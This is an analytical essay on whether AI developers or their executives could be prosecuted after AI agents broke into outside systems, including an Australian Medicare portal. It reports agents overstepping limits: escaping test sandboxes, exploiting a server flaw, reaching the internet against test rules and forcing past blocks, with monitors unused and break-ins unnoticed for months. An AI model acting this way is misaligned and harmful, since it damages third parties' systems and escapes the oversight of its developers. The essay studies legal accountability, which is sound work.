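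The agent made the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or credentials, or deleted anything. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agent reached four government systems in all. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, describes the other three only as potentially compromised.

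No Australian agency noticed the break-in. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's security team reviewed past test and training runs, and by 12 August it had recorded the incident. On 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, it emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public and checks once a day. Staff read the email on the 11th and confirmed the flaw on the 15th, but did not ask OpenAI for details until the 22nd. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

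Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach on 24 September. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner. It apologised on 29 September, and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Sam Altman earlier in September and said that Altman hadn't mentioned the breach.

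The delay hurt OpenAI's reputation, but it does little to support a hacking charge, which depends on what people knew and intended on 18 June. Only one of the warnings OpenAI has described came before that date. Around 26 May, a team saw agents using the internet against the rules of a test.

### Rex Patrick's question

Within two days of the announcement, the news site Michael West published *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?* by Rex Patrick, a former independent senator for South Australia who campaigns for government transparency. Patrick (2026) notes that an AI bot has no legal personality and can't be jailed, then asks who should answer for its criminal acts and what the authorities should do now.

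Patrick writes that AI "is already engaging in criminal activity", which assumes that the agent's break-in was a crime. It was a crime only if a person or company caused it with the state of mind that the offence requires. On the published facts, the answer to the question in his title is probably nobody.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" and that its officers should be held accountable, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). In November he went further and said that the people in charge of AI companies needed to be criminally liable, because the companies were almost too rich to fine. He also thought the hacks were easy to prevent, because a company can disconnect the computer from the internet. That would have worked for OpenAI's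 hacking tests in July, but not in this case, because an agent needs a connection to research medical spending online. OpenAI would have had to restrict or monitor what the agent did there.

### The computer offences in the Criminal Code

The federal hacking offences are in Part 10.7 of the Commonwealth Criminal Code. The closest to the Medicare breach is section 478.1, unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data, which carries up to two years in prison. The prosecution must prove three things:

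- The defendant caused the access or modification.
- The defendant intended to cause it.
- The defendant knew that it was unauthorised.

The first is easier to prove than its American equivalent. Under the Code, a person "causes" access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether OpenAI or its agent had entered the server. The employee who started the research task probably contributed enough.

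OpenAI could dispute whether the data were restricted, because the Code protects data behind an access control system and the agent needed no password. But the portal's public page was meant to return statistics, not program files, and the agent had to exploit a flaw to read those files. If the server's settings normally blocked visitors from them, a court could well treat them as restricted. The published statistics would not be restricted data. The test file might count as a modification, because the Code's definition of modification includes adding data.

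The case would probably fail on intention and knowledge. Under the Code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Whoever asked an agent to read about medical spending presumably expected it to do only that, and nothing published suggests they foresaw an attack on the portal. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer at Sutton Laurence King, told Information Age that proving fault would be "very difficult" where an agent acts in ways its operator did not direct or foresee. Hattie named the restricted data offence as a relevant example but did not say whether OpenAI had committed it.

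A more serious offence, section 477.2, carries up to ten years in prison. It covers a person who causes a modification to data, knowing it is unauthorised, and is reckless about whether it will impair data. Recklessness is enough for the impairment but not for the modification itself, and one small test file is weak evidence of any risk. The American offence of reckless damage has a similar limit.

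### Proving fault from a company's culture

Part 2.5 of the Code offers another way to prove a company's intention. It first attributes to the company what its employees, agents and officers do within the scope of their work. "Agent" means a person or firm acting for the company, and a court would be unlikely to read it as covering software. The prosecution would therefore rely on what OpenAI's staff did when they set the AI agent to work.

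The company must also have the required state of mind. Under section 12.3, a court attributes intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that authorised or permitted the offence, even tacitly. A prosecutor can prove authorisation or permission by showing that the board or a senior manager was involved, that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" breaking the relevant law, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required obeying it. Slabe mentions Australia's approach as one attempt to establish corporate fault without relying on any one person's state of mind.

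The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, either in the whole company or in the part where the events took place. A prosecutor could therefore focus on the research team and ask for its instructions to agents, its records of earlier runs and its messages about them. If the team had repeatedly seen agents force their way past blocks, praised the results and never told anyone to stop, that would be strong evidence of tolerance, even if nobody had thought about the Medicare portal.

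Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT University, began to make such an argument in comments to Information Age. She called the word "misaligned" a bit disingenuous, because the models are programmed to overcome obstacles. But a developer can reward persistence without tolerating hacking. Evidence of how OpenAI reacted when persistence led to a break-in would be more useful. So far the public knows only that OpenAI missed this break-in for almost two months, then found it through its own review and reported it.

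Under American federal law, a company is guilty through its employees, and a court cannot combine what several of them knew to establish an intention that none of them had. The Australian rule allows a court to attribute intention to the company based on its habits, which may make conviction easier in cases like those of the rogue agents. Conviction can be harder in other cases, because an Australian prosecutor would still have to show that the company had authorised or permitted the crime, while an American company can be convicted because one junior employee broke the law against orders.

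OpenAI could also reasonably argue that the rule doesn't apply at all. Section 12.3 applies to a company that permits "the commission of the offence", and hacking without intention is not an offence. If no human meant the agent to enter the portal, there may have been no offence for the company to permit. A prosecutor would reply that this reading defeats the purpose of the rule, which was to reach companies that are at fault even when no individual is. There is little case law on this point, because prosecutors have rarely relied on corporate culture since Part 2.5 began to apply to federal offences generally in 2001.

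Even a successful prosecution of the company would send nobody to prison, because Part 2.5 attributes fault to the company and not to its directors. To jail Altman, a prosecutor would have to prove that he substantially contributed to the access, intended it and knew it was unauthorised. If he were charged instead with helping the company, the Code would still require proof that he intended to help commit an offence.

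The fine would also be small. Where an offence specifies only imprisonment, a general formula converts the prison term into a fine and multiplies that fine by five for a company. Under section 478.1, the maximum in June 2026 was therefore A$198,000. Even with a separate charge for each of the four systems, the fines would total less than A$800,000, which tends to support Walsh's complaint about fines.

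### Charging a company and its executives in the United States

Australian courts can hear the case even if everyone involved was in California. The computer offences apply to conduct abroad that has a result in Australia, and the agent reached data on Australian government systems. If the conduct took place entirely in another country and the accused is neither an Australian citizen nor an Australian company, the attorney-general must consent in writing to the prosecution. The accused also has a defence if the other country has no corresponding offence, but that defence would normally fail for conduct in the United States, which has its own hacking law.

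Getting evidence is easier than getting a defendant. Australia and the United States have a treaty on mutual assistance in criminal matters, so Australian police could ask the Justice Department to help them obtain OpenAI's internal messages. The messages would be essential for proving a corporate culture. The request could fail if the American authorities did not want to cooperate.

Australia cannot extradite a company, but it could summon OpenAI to court and collect a fine from any assets OpenAI has in the country. American courts do not enforce foreign criminal fines. The government has more influence through its approvals and contracts. *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the breach had intensified scrutiny of data centre approvals, and that the Greens senator Mehreen Faruqi wanted a moratorium on new data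 centres until AI regulation was in place. Losing permission to build a data centre could cost a developer far more than A$198,000.

An executive could in principle be extradited to Australia. Its treaty with the United States covers conduct that both countries can punish with more than a year in prison. The Australian offence carries up to two years, but the basic American offence of obtaining information carries at most one. Australia would therefore probably have to show that the conduct matched the aggravated form of the American offence, for example because the offender had acted for commercial advantage.

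An American judge would then ask whether there was probable cause that the executive had committed the crime. The published facts don't establish it, since they don't show that any executive knew what the agent was doing. Even if a judge approved the request, the secretary of state could refuse it, and an administration that wants American companies to beat China in AI would have little reason to extradite the head of one. An executive charged in Australia would mostly have to avoid travelling there, or to other countries that might arrest them on Australia's behalf.

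### The rapid review and a possible new offence

Albanese said on the day of the announcement that there would "obviously be legal consequences", and a taskforce was to consider possible law enforcement. His department (PM&C) began a rapid review the same day. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered whether current offences, liabilities and penalties were enough to deter such incidents.

The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all, but kept the findings secret. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), recommendation 8 is that officials consider two changes to criminal law, separately or together. These are criminal penalties for egregious breaches of AI regulations and a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed caused harm and the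 company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

The second option closely resembles Slabe's proposal, and Australia has used the idea before. Since 2024, an Australian company has been guilty of a crime if an associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent the bribery. Dynamic Business reported in *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* that no other country had passed a law like this for AI companies.

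Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Someone who fires a gun they believe is empty is not guilty of murder, but may be guilty of manslaughter if the mistake was gross enough. Burke's comparison therefore supports an offence based on carelessness. A trial for the proposed offence would examine the safeguards OpenAI had removed and why nobody noticed the breach until August. But Albanese called the incident's effect on personal privacy "minor", and the recommendation sets no threshold for harm. When reporters asked whether the June breach would have violated the new laws, he did not answer directly.

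The failure-to-prevent offence, as described, would punish only companies. The option on regulatory breaches could apply to executives if parliament gave them personal duties, and it is the more likely route to the prison sentences Walsh seems to want. The government plans to make developers maintain security controls, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly and allow independent evaluation. A manager who knowingly ignored one of these duties would be much easier to prosecute than one whose agent unexpectedly hacked a portal.

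Recommendation 4 is in some tension with all this. Under it, the government would explore protections for developers that report incidents and near misses. These would be similar to existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies can do with information a company gives them after a cyberattack. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI told it. A developer that expected its report to be used as evidence against it might not report an incident unless the penalty for silence were heavier.

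The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027, along with a new regulator that can impose significant penalties. It has not said whether the bill will contain either criminal option. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported in November that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach, and by early December there was no public sign of a charge against the company or its staff. Australian law sets no time limit for prosecuting the restricted data offence, so new evidence could still lead to a charge, but any new offence would apply only to later incidents.

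## How executives are jailed in other industries, and whether it deters

American courts have sent executives to prison over contaminated eggs, contaminated peanuts and an unsafe coal mine. None of them set out to hurt anyone, so their cases resemble the rogue agent incidents more than an ordinary hacker's case does. The egg producers were jailed because they had the power to prevent the harm and didn't. The peanut and coal executives were jailed because prosecutors proved that they knew about the wrongdoing or had agreed to it.

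### Guilty because of the job

The responsible corporate officer doctrine began with the prosecution of a small drug wholesaler in Buffalo, New York, and its president, Joseph Dotterweich. The company bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label, and some shipments were adulterated or misbranded. The jury couldn't agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody had shown that he knew of the shipments. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction 5–4. The majority reasoned that consumers can't protect themselves from bad drugs, so Congress could put the risk on people who at least had the chance to find out about them.

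The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse. Its inspectors then found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse in late 1971 and again in March 1972. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more constructive than they were doing. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

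The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that conviction too and set out what prosecutors must prove. Besides the violation itself, they must show that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent it or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. If the officer offers some evidence that he was powerless, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. Delegating the work is not a defence by itself. Park's reliance on his subordinates looked especially weak because mostly the same people looked after both warehouses, and the FDA had already written to him about their failures at one of them.

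Dotterweich also received only fines and probation. Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, who ran Quality Egg in Iowa, went to prison under the doctrine. In 2010 the company's eggs gave salmonella to an estimated 56,000 people. Inspectors found rodents in the barns and manure piled to the rafters of one building. The eggs tested positive at about 39 times the national rate. The DeCosters pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and the government accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. A judge fined each of them $100,000 and sentenced each to three months in prison.

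The DeCosters appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported them in its *United States v. DeCoster* (2016) brief, arguing that the Constitution forbids prison for a strict liability offence. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Iowa and neighbouring states, ruled against them by two votes to one in *United States v. Austin DeCoster* (2016). The majority relied on a finding that the DeCosters "knew or should have known" of the risks and the remedies, and one of the two judges wrote separately that *Park* requires negligence. The dissenting judge saw no guilty mind, and perhaps not even negligence. Both judges who upheld the prison terms therefore thought the DeCosters had been careless, although lawyers often call the offence one of strict liability.

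Under current law, the responsible corporate officer doctrine can't be applied to the July break-ins. It determines who answers for an offence but doesn't remove any element of it. It works so well for food and drugs because the basic crime there requires no guilty mind. Hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access, and proof that Sam Altman could have prevented the Hugging Face breach would not prove that anyone intended it. Some environmental statutes name responsible corporate officers as possible defendants, but prosecutors must still prove the state of mind the offence requires.

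Congress would have to create an offence for AI, because no federal statute makes it a crime for a developer to lose control of an agent. In the *Dotterweich* case, Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that only Congress can define a crime and say who commits it. The majority thought Congress had done so for drugs.

Suppose Congress made it an offence for a developer to let an agent under test enter an outsider's computer, even if nobody at the company knew, and applied the *Park* rule to the company's officers. A prosecutor would need proof of the break-in, which OpenAI and Anthropic have published, and records showing who had the authority to order monitoring, check connections or stop a test. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei would be plausible defendants. The law does not demand the impossible, so Altman could argue that nobody could have blocked an escape through an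 unknown flaw. A prosecutor would reply that OpenAI had monitors but didn't use them on these tests.

The most useful extra evidence would be a warning like the FDA's letter to Park, such as a message telling Altman that agents had taken over an internal server on 5 July. Prosecutors wouldn't need one, but jurors would probably want it. Park got his letter because a government inspector had visited his warehouse. No American agency routinely inspects the places where developers test hacking agents, so any warning an executive gets comes from his own staff.

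Sentences would be short. When the Eighth Circuit upheld the DeCosters' three-month sentences, it reasoned that even the one-year maximum was a relatively small penalty, and contrasted it with a felony carrying up to two years. A law that exposed an executive to five or ten years in prison for an oversight would be much harder to defend against a constitutional challenge. Executives who have received long sentences usually did something worse than fail to supervise.

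### What the peanut and coal executives knew

Stewart Parnell ran the Peanut Corporation of America, whose products caused a salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009 that sickened more than 700 people and was linked to nine deaths. The company had shipped peanut products with certificates saying they were free of salmonella when tests had found it or nobody had tested them. When an employee told Parnell that one shipment was waiting for test results, he wrote back, "Just ship it." Two former plant managers testified against him. In 2014 a jury convicted him of fraud, conspiracy and selling adulterated food with intent to defraud, and a judge later sentenced him to 28 years in prison.

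Parnell and the DeCosters sold food carrying the same kind of bacteria, and the DeCosters' eggs probably made far more people ill. Parnell's sentence was over a hundred times longer because he had lied to customers to get their money.

The AI equivalent would be an executive who sold a model with a report that it had passed a containment test, when it had failed or never been tested. A prosecutor would need the false report, the real results, and messages or witnesses showing that the executive knew the report was false. Rob Bonta's civil complaint that OpenAI misdescribed its monitoring is somewhat similar, but a prosecutor bringing a fraud case against Altman would have to prove that he knew the description was false and used it to obtain money. Ordering tests to restart before anyone had checked the sandbox would show bad judgement, but it wouldn't be fraud unless somebody was deceived.

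Don Blankenship, the chief executive of Massey Energy, is the better comparison for someone accused of putting speed before safety. In April 2010 an explosion at the company's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Inspectors had cited the mine hundreds of times in the years before, and Blankenship had received regular reports of the violations. At his trial, jurors heard recordings he had made of his own phone calls, and a former Massey executive testified that company leaders thought it cheaper to pay fines than to prevent every violation. In 2015 the jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to wilfully break mine safety rules, but acquitted him of felony charges about statements to investors and regulators. The judge sentenced him to a year in prison, the maximum for the misdemeanour.

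A jury convicted Don Blankenship, the former chief executive of Massey Energy, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, not of causing the 2010 explosion that killed 29 miners at the company's Upper Big Branch mine. Prosecutors therefore did not have to prove that he had foreseen the deaths. This makes the case a promising model for prosecuting AI executives, because nobody can reliably predict what an agent will do.

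This kind of prosecution depends on having rules to enforce. Federal law specified how Massey had to ventilate a mine and control coal dust, but no comparable federal rules specify how a developer must isolate a hacking agent. If Congress adopted binding rules, a prosecutor would look for repeated reports of violations that reached the chief executive, requests for money or staff to fix them, and refusals. A single lapse like Anthropic's open connection wouldn't be enough. OpenAI's alerts of May, June and July look more like a pattern, but nothing published shows that they reached Altman, let alone that he agreed to ignore them.

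### Making a manager answerable in advance

Legislators can also decide in advance how to make a particular manager responsible for a duty. Under the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, the regulator Ofcom can demand information from an internet company and require it to name a senior manager responsible for the response. If the company then commits an offence, such as giving false information, the manager is also guilty unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The more serious information offences carry up to two years in prison.

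Managers can also be guilty if a company disobeys certain formal orders from Ofcom on child safety and they consented to this, connived in it or caused it by neglect. A harmful post alone does not put them at risk of prison, because Ofcom must first find a breach and order specific steps, which gives the company a chance to put things right.

An AI law on this model would require each developer to name a manager for its dangerous tests, and would let a regulator order the developer to use monitors or stop testing. Prosecutors would rely mostly on documents showing the order, the manager's appointment and the company's failure to comply, and wouldn't have to explain how the agent had escaped. But the law would have done nothing about the July breach unless a regulator had known about the earlier escapes and given an order in time.

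Britain also passed a broader law, the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which makes companies liable for crimes committed by their senior managers, according to the New Law Journal. Calls to jail executives require the opposite, which is holding executives liable for their companies' crimes.

American law on money laundering offers another model. Slabe points out that Congress has made it a crime for a financial firm wilfully to run without an adequate programme against laundering, and that this crime was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. That year a judge also sentenced Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, to four months in prison for failing to maintain such a programme. Prosecutors didn't have to show that he had laundered anything himself. A similar duty to maintain a containment programme would work well for AI developers, since it would apply before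 any break-in. One weakness of federal prosecutions is that the president can pardon the people convicted, as President Trump did with Zhao in October 2025.

Few of the people calling for jail have relied on any of these precedents, although the food and mining cases would have supported most of their arguments better than the comparisons they used. Slabe cites *Dotterweich* and *Park*, but to support an offence that only a company could commit. Slabe also helped introduce workplace manslaughter laws in Australia, under which an officer can get up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a worker's death, but has not proposed the same for AI. Giorgos Tsetis argues from the experience of running a supplement company under personal liability, which is similar in principle to the *Park* model. Dean Baker drew a comparison with drunk drivers, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar with nuclear weapons,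 and Josh Hawley with defective products.

### Whether the threat of prison makes companies safer

Baker assumes that executives who fear prison will take more care. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) tested the wider claim that legal measures reduce corporate crime in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, which assesses research on social policy. They searched for published and unpublished work and found 265 eligible studies. Some examined official records of violations, while others asked people what they would do in a hypothetical business situation.

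The reviewers grouped the results by type of measure, by whether the study looked at individuals, companies or whole areas, and by whether it followed them over time. They calculated an average effect for each group with enough data. Sixteen of the 25 averages pointed towards less crime, but only four were statistically significant, and none of those four was for punishment alone.

The largest group of results on punishment and individual offending had an average correlation of 0.029 across 11 results, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The equivalent figure for companies was 0.083, and both could be due to chance. The four statistically significant averages came from regulatory measures, such as inspections, and from combinations of different measures. Even the combinations had correlations of only about 0.1, and some of the other results for regulation linked it to more offending.

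The review's data don't rule out a modest deterrent effect from prison, because most of the averages rested on fewer than ten studies and the reviewers did not separate prison for executives from other punishments. But the less rigorous studies tended to find more deterrence, so there is no good reason to expect better research to reveal a large effect.

A later version, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), covered 58 studies and again found the most consistent deterrence where governments combined several measures. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016), a response by one of the best-known scholars of regulation, also emphasised inspections and a mixture of methods. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) set out the plan for an updated review, which has been under way since at least that year.

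More recent research has not settled whether jailing executives deters corporate crime. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time. It notes that companies rarely face criminal sanctions, so researchers have little to measure, and that nobody knows how criminal, civil and regulatory enforcement work in combination. It also warns that managers who find regulation unfair may break more rules out of defiance.

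South Korea has come closest to trying what Baker wants. Under its Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, chief executives and other responsible managers can go to prison if an inadequate safety system leads to a serious accident. Construction Law International's *Country Updates* (2024) puts the maximum fine for these executives and managers at a billion won, or roughly $700,000. If someone dies, the penalty is a fine or at least a year in prison.

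The results so far are disappointing. In August 2025 the National Assembly's research service reported that deaths had not fallen significantly except at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees, according to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. The service examined all 1,252 cases under the law and found that 73% were unresolved and that courts had suspended 85.7% of the prison sentences. An employers' federation counted 29 convictions in the first 31 verdicts, but only two people were actually imprisoned, Asia Business Daily reported.

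There is some evidence on the other side. *Fewer workers die at industrial sites*, a Korean news report from March 2024, described a second consecutive annual fall in deaths, including 12 fewer at the larger workplaces the law then covered. Government officials doubted that the law was responsible, because deaths had fallen in larger factories but risen on large building sites. Bizhankook also reports that the number of construction starts dropped by about 24% in 2023 and another 6% in 2024, which would tend to reduce building-site deaths regardless of the law.

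Most convicted managers in Korea have avoided prison. The Korean experience therefore shows that a severe statute may produce little punishment, but not what would happen if executives expected prison. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, and AI companies have had little reason to expect discovery. One of Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for about seven months.

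For the threat of prison to work, executives also need to be able to prevent the harm. Park and Hahn (2024), in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, used game theory to show that punishing executives more harshly does not guarantee fewer accidents, and that much depends on how far executives control their workers. AI executives have a further problem because their engineers don't fully control the agents. Fear of prison could plausibly get monitors switched on and connections checked, since a manager can order both in an afternoon, but it is much less likely to produce an agent that never tries to escape.

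### Less disclosure

Most of what the public knows about the incidents comes from the companies that caused them. Without their disclosures, Hugging Face would still have announced its own breach, but Anthropic's break-ins might never have become public. If publishing those cases could have put Amodei in prison, his lawyers might have advised him to say as little as the law allowed. The law may have allowed him to say nothing, at least to regulators. Slabe cites a Lawfare analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, which concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require even the Hugging Face breach to be reported.

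The usual reply is to make reporting compulsory and punish concealment more heavily than the accident. A company, unlike an individual, can't refuse to report on the grounds that it would incriminate itself. Concealment is also easier to prosecute than an accident, because someone has to decide to do it. But a company has to report only what it knows about, and a developer could protect itself by searching its old transcripts less thoroughly than Anthropic did. A reporting rule would therefore also need to require developers to look for incidents.

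Legislators could also protect people who report promptly. American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA system can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although this doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI might protect a company that reported an escape within days, but not one whose managers had ignored previous escapes. Companies would then still share most of the information, and prosecutors could still pursue the worst cases. The objection is serious against a law that punishes every break-in, but much weaker against one that punishes reckless testing, which is how Hawley describes his bill.

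### Blame for junior staff

Prosecutors find it easier to convict people close to an accident, because logs and witnesses connect them to it. After the Upper Big Branch mine explosion, a mine superintendent got 21 months and a security chief got three years for offences that included misleading inspectors. Both sentences were longer than the one given to Blankenship, the chief executive. At OpenAI, the easiest people to convict would be the staff who were on call on 27 June.

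The *Park* rule partly addresses this, since it focuses on people with authority. But in *Dotterweich* the U.S. Supreme Court declined to define which employees count as responsible and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries, so the head of a sandbox team might qualify as easily as the chief executive.

A lawyer explained in Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions* that Korea's law was also meant to hold top executives responsible, because courts had been punishing plant managers while headquarters neglected safety spending. In February 2026 a court acquitted Jeong Dowon, chairman of the Sampyo group, over a quarry collapse that happened two days after the law took effect. Prosecutors said he had condoned a dangerous way of digging. The judge found too little evidence of this, and noted that a separate chief executive ran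 the safety organisation and its budget. Altman could similarly argue that someone else ran OpenAI's tests.

Naming a manager in advance, as the British law allows, prevents that argument but can create a different kind of scapegoat. When Braithwaite interviewed drug company executives for a book published in 1984, some told him about the "vice-president responsible for going to jail". A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring companies to give the named manager control of the budget and the power to stop a test. It could also keep the chief executive liable for refusing that manager's requests.

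Personal liability can also encourage paperwork. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* reports that workers at Korean sites complain that everyone is occupied with such documents. An AI company could easily produce signed sandbox checks, but an inspector would learn more by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox than by reading them.

### Punishment for what nobody could predict

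An executive can reasonably complain that no one can foresee everything an agent will do. The problem may get worse as agents delegate work. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Farrar, describes one agent splitting a task among thousands of others, after which no human can easily reconstruct who decided what.

The law doesn't usually require anyone to predict the exact course of an accident, and nobody had to foresee which eggs would make which child ill. OpenAI could not have known that its agents would choose Hugging Face, but it was telling them to hack, and its staff had seen them get onto the internet. *Park*'s powerlessness defence and the reasonable precautions defence in Slabe's proposal would both protect an executive who had done what they could. Slabe would put the burden of proof on the company, but a law that could send someone to prison should probably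 leave it with the prosecution.

A legislature could avoid most of the difficulty by punishing executives for how their company runs a test, not for what the agent does next. An executive can't predict an agent's route out of a sandbox, but can find out whether the monitors are on. The duties would have to be specific. After a fire killed 23 people at the Korean battery maker Aricell, an appeal court cut the chief executive's sentence from 15 years to four in April 2026, partly because the safety rules did not expressly require emergency exits on the floor in question. Prosecutors have appealed. A statute that required only that AI developers test "safely" would risk the same result.

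Some harm would still be nobody's fault. *Who Goes to Jail When AI Kills?*, from the newsletter Sentinel Intelligence (2026), suggests paying victims from a fund financed by the industry, much as New Zealand has since 1974 paid people injured in accidents, regardless of fault. The fund would recover its costs from anyone later found negligent, and criminal law would apply only to deliberate acts. Victims would be paid sooner than they could be through a trial, but an executive who knowingly ran a dangerous test, hoping nobody would be hurt, would escape prosecution. Blankenship's conviction suggests that such an executive can be convicted once there are safety rules to break.
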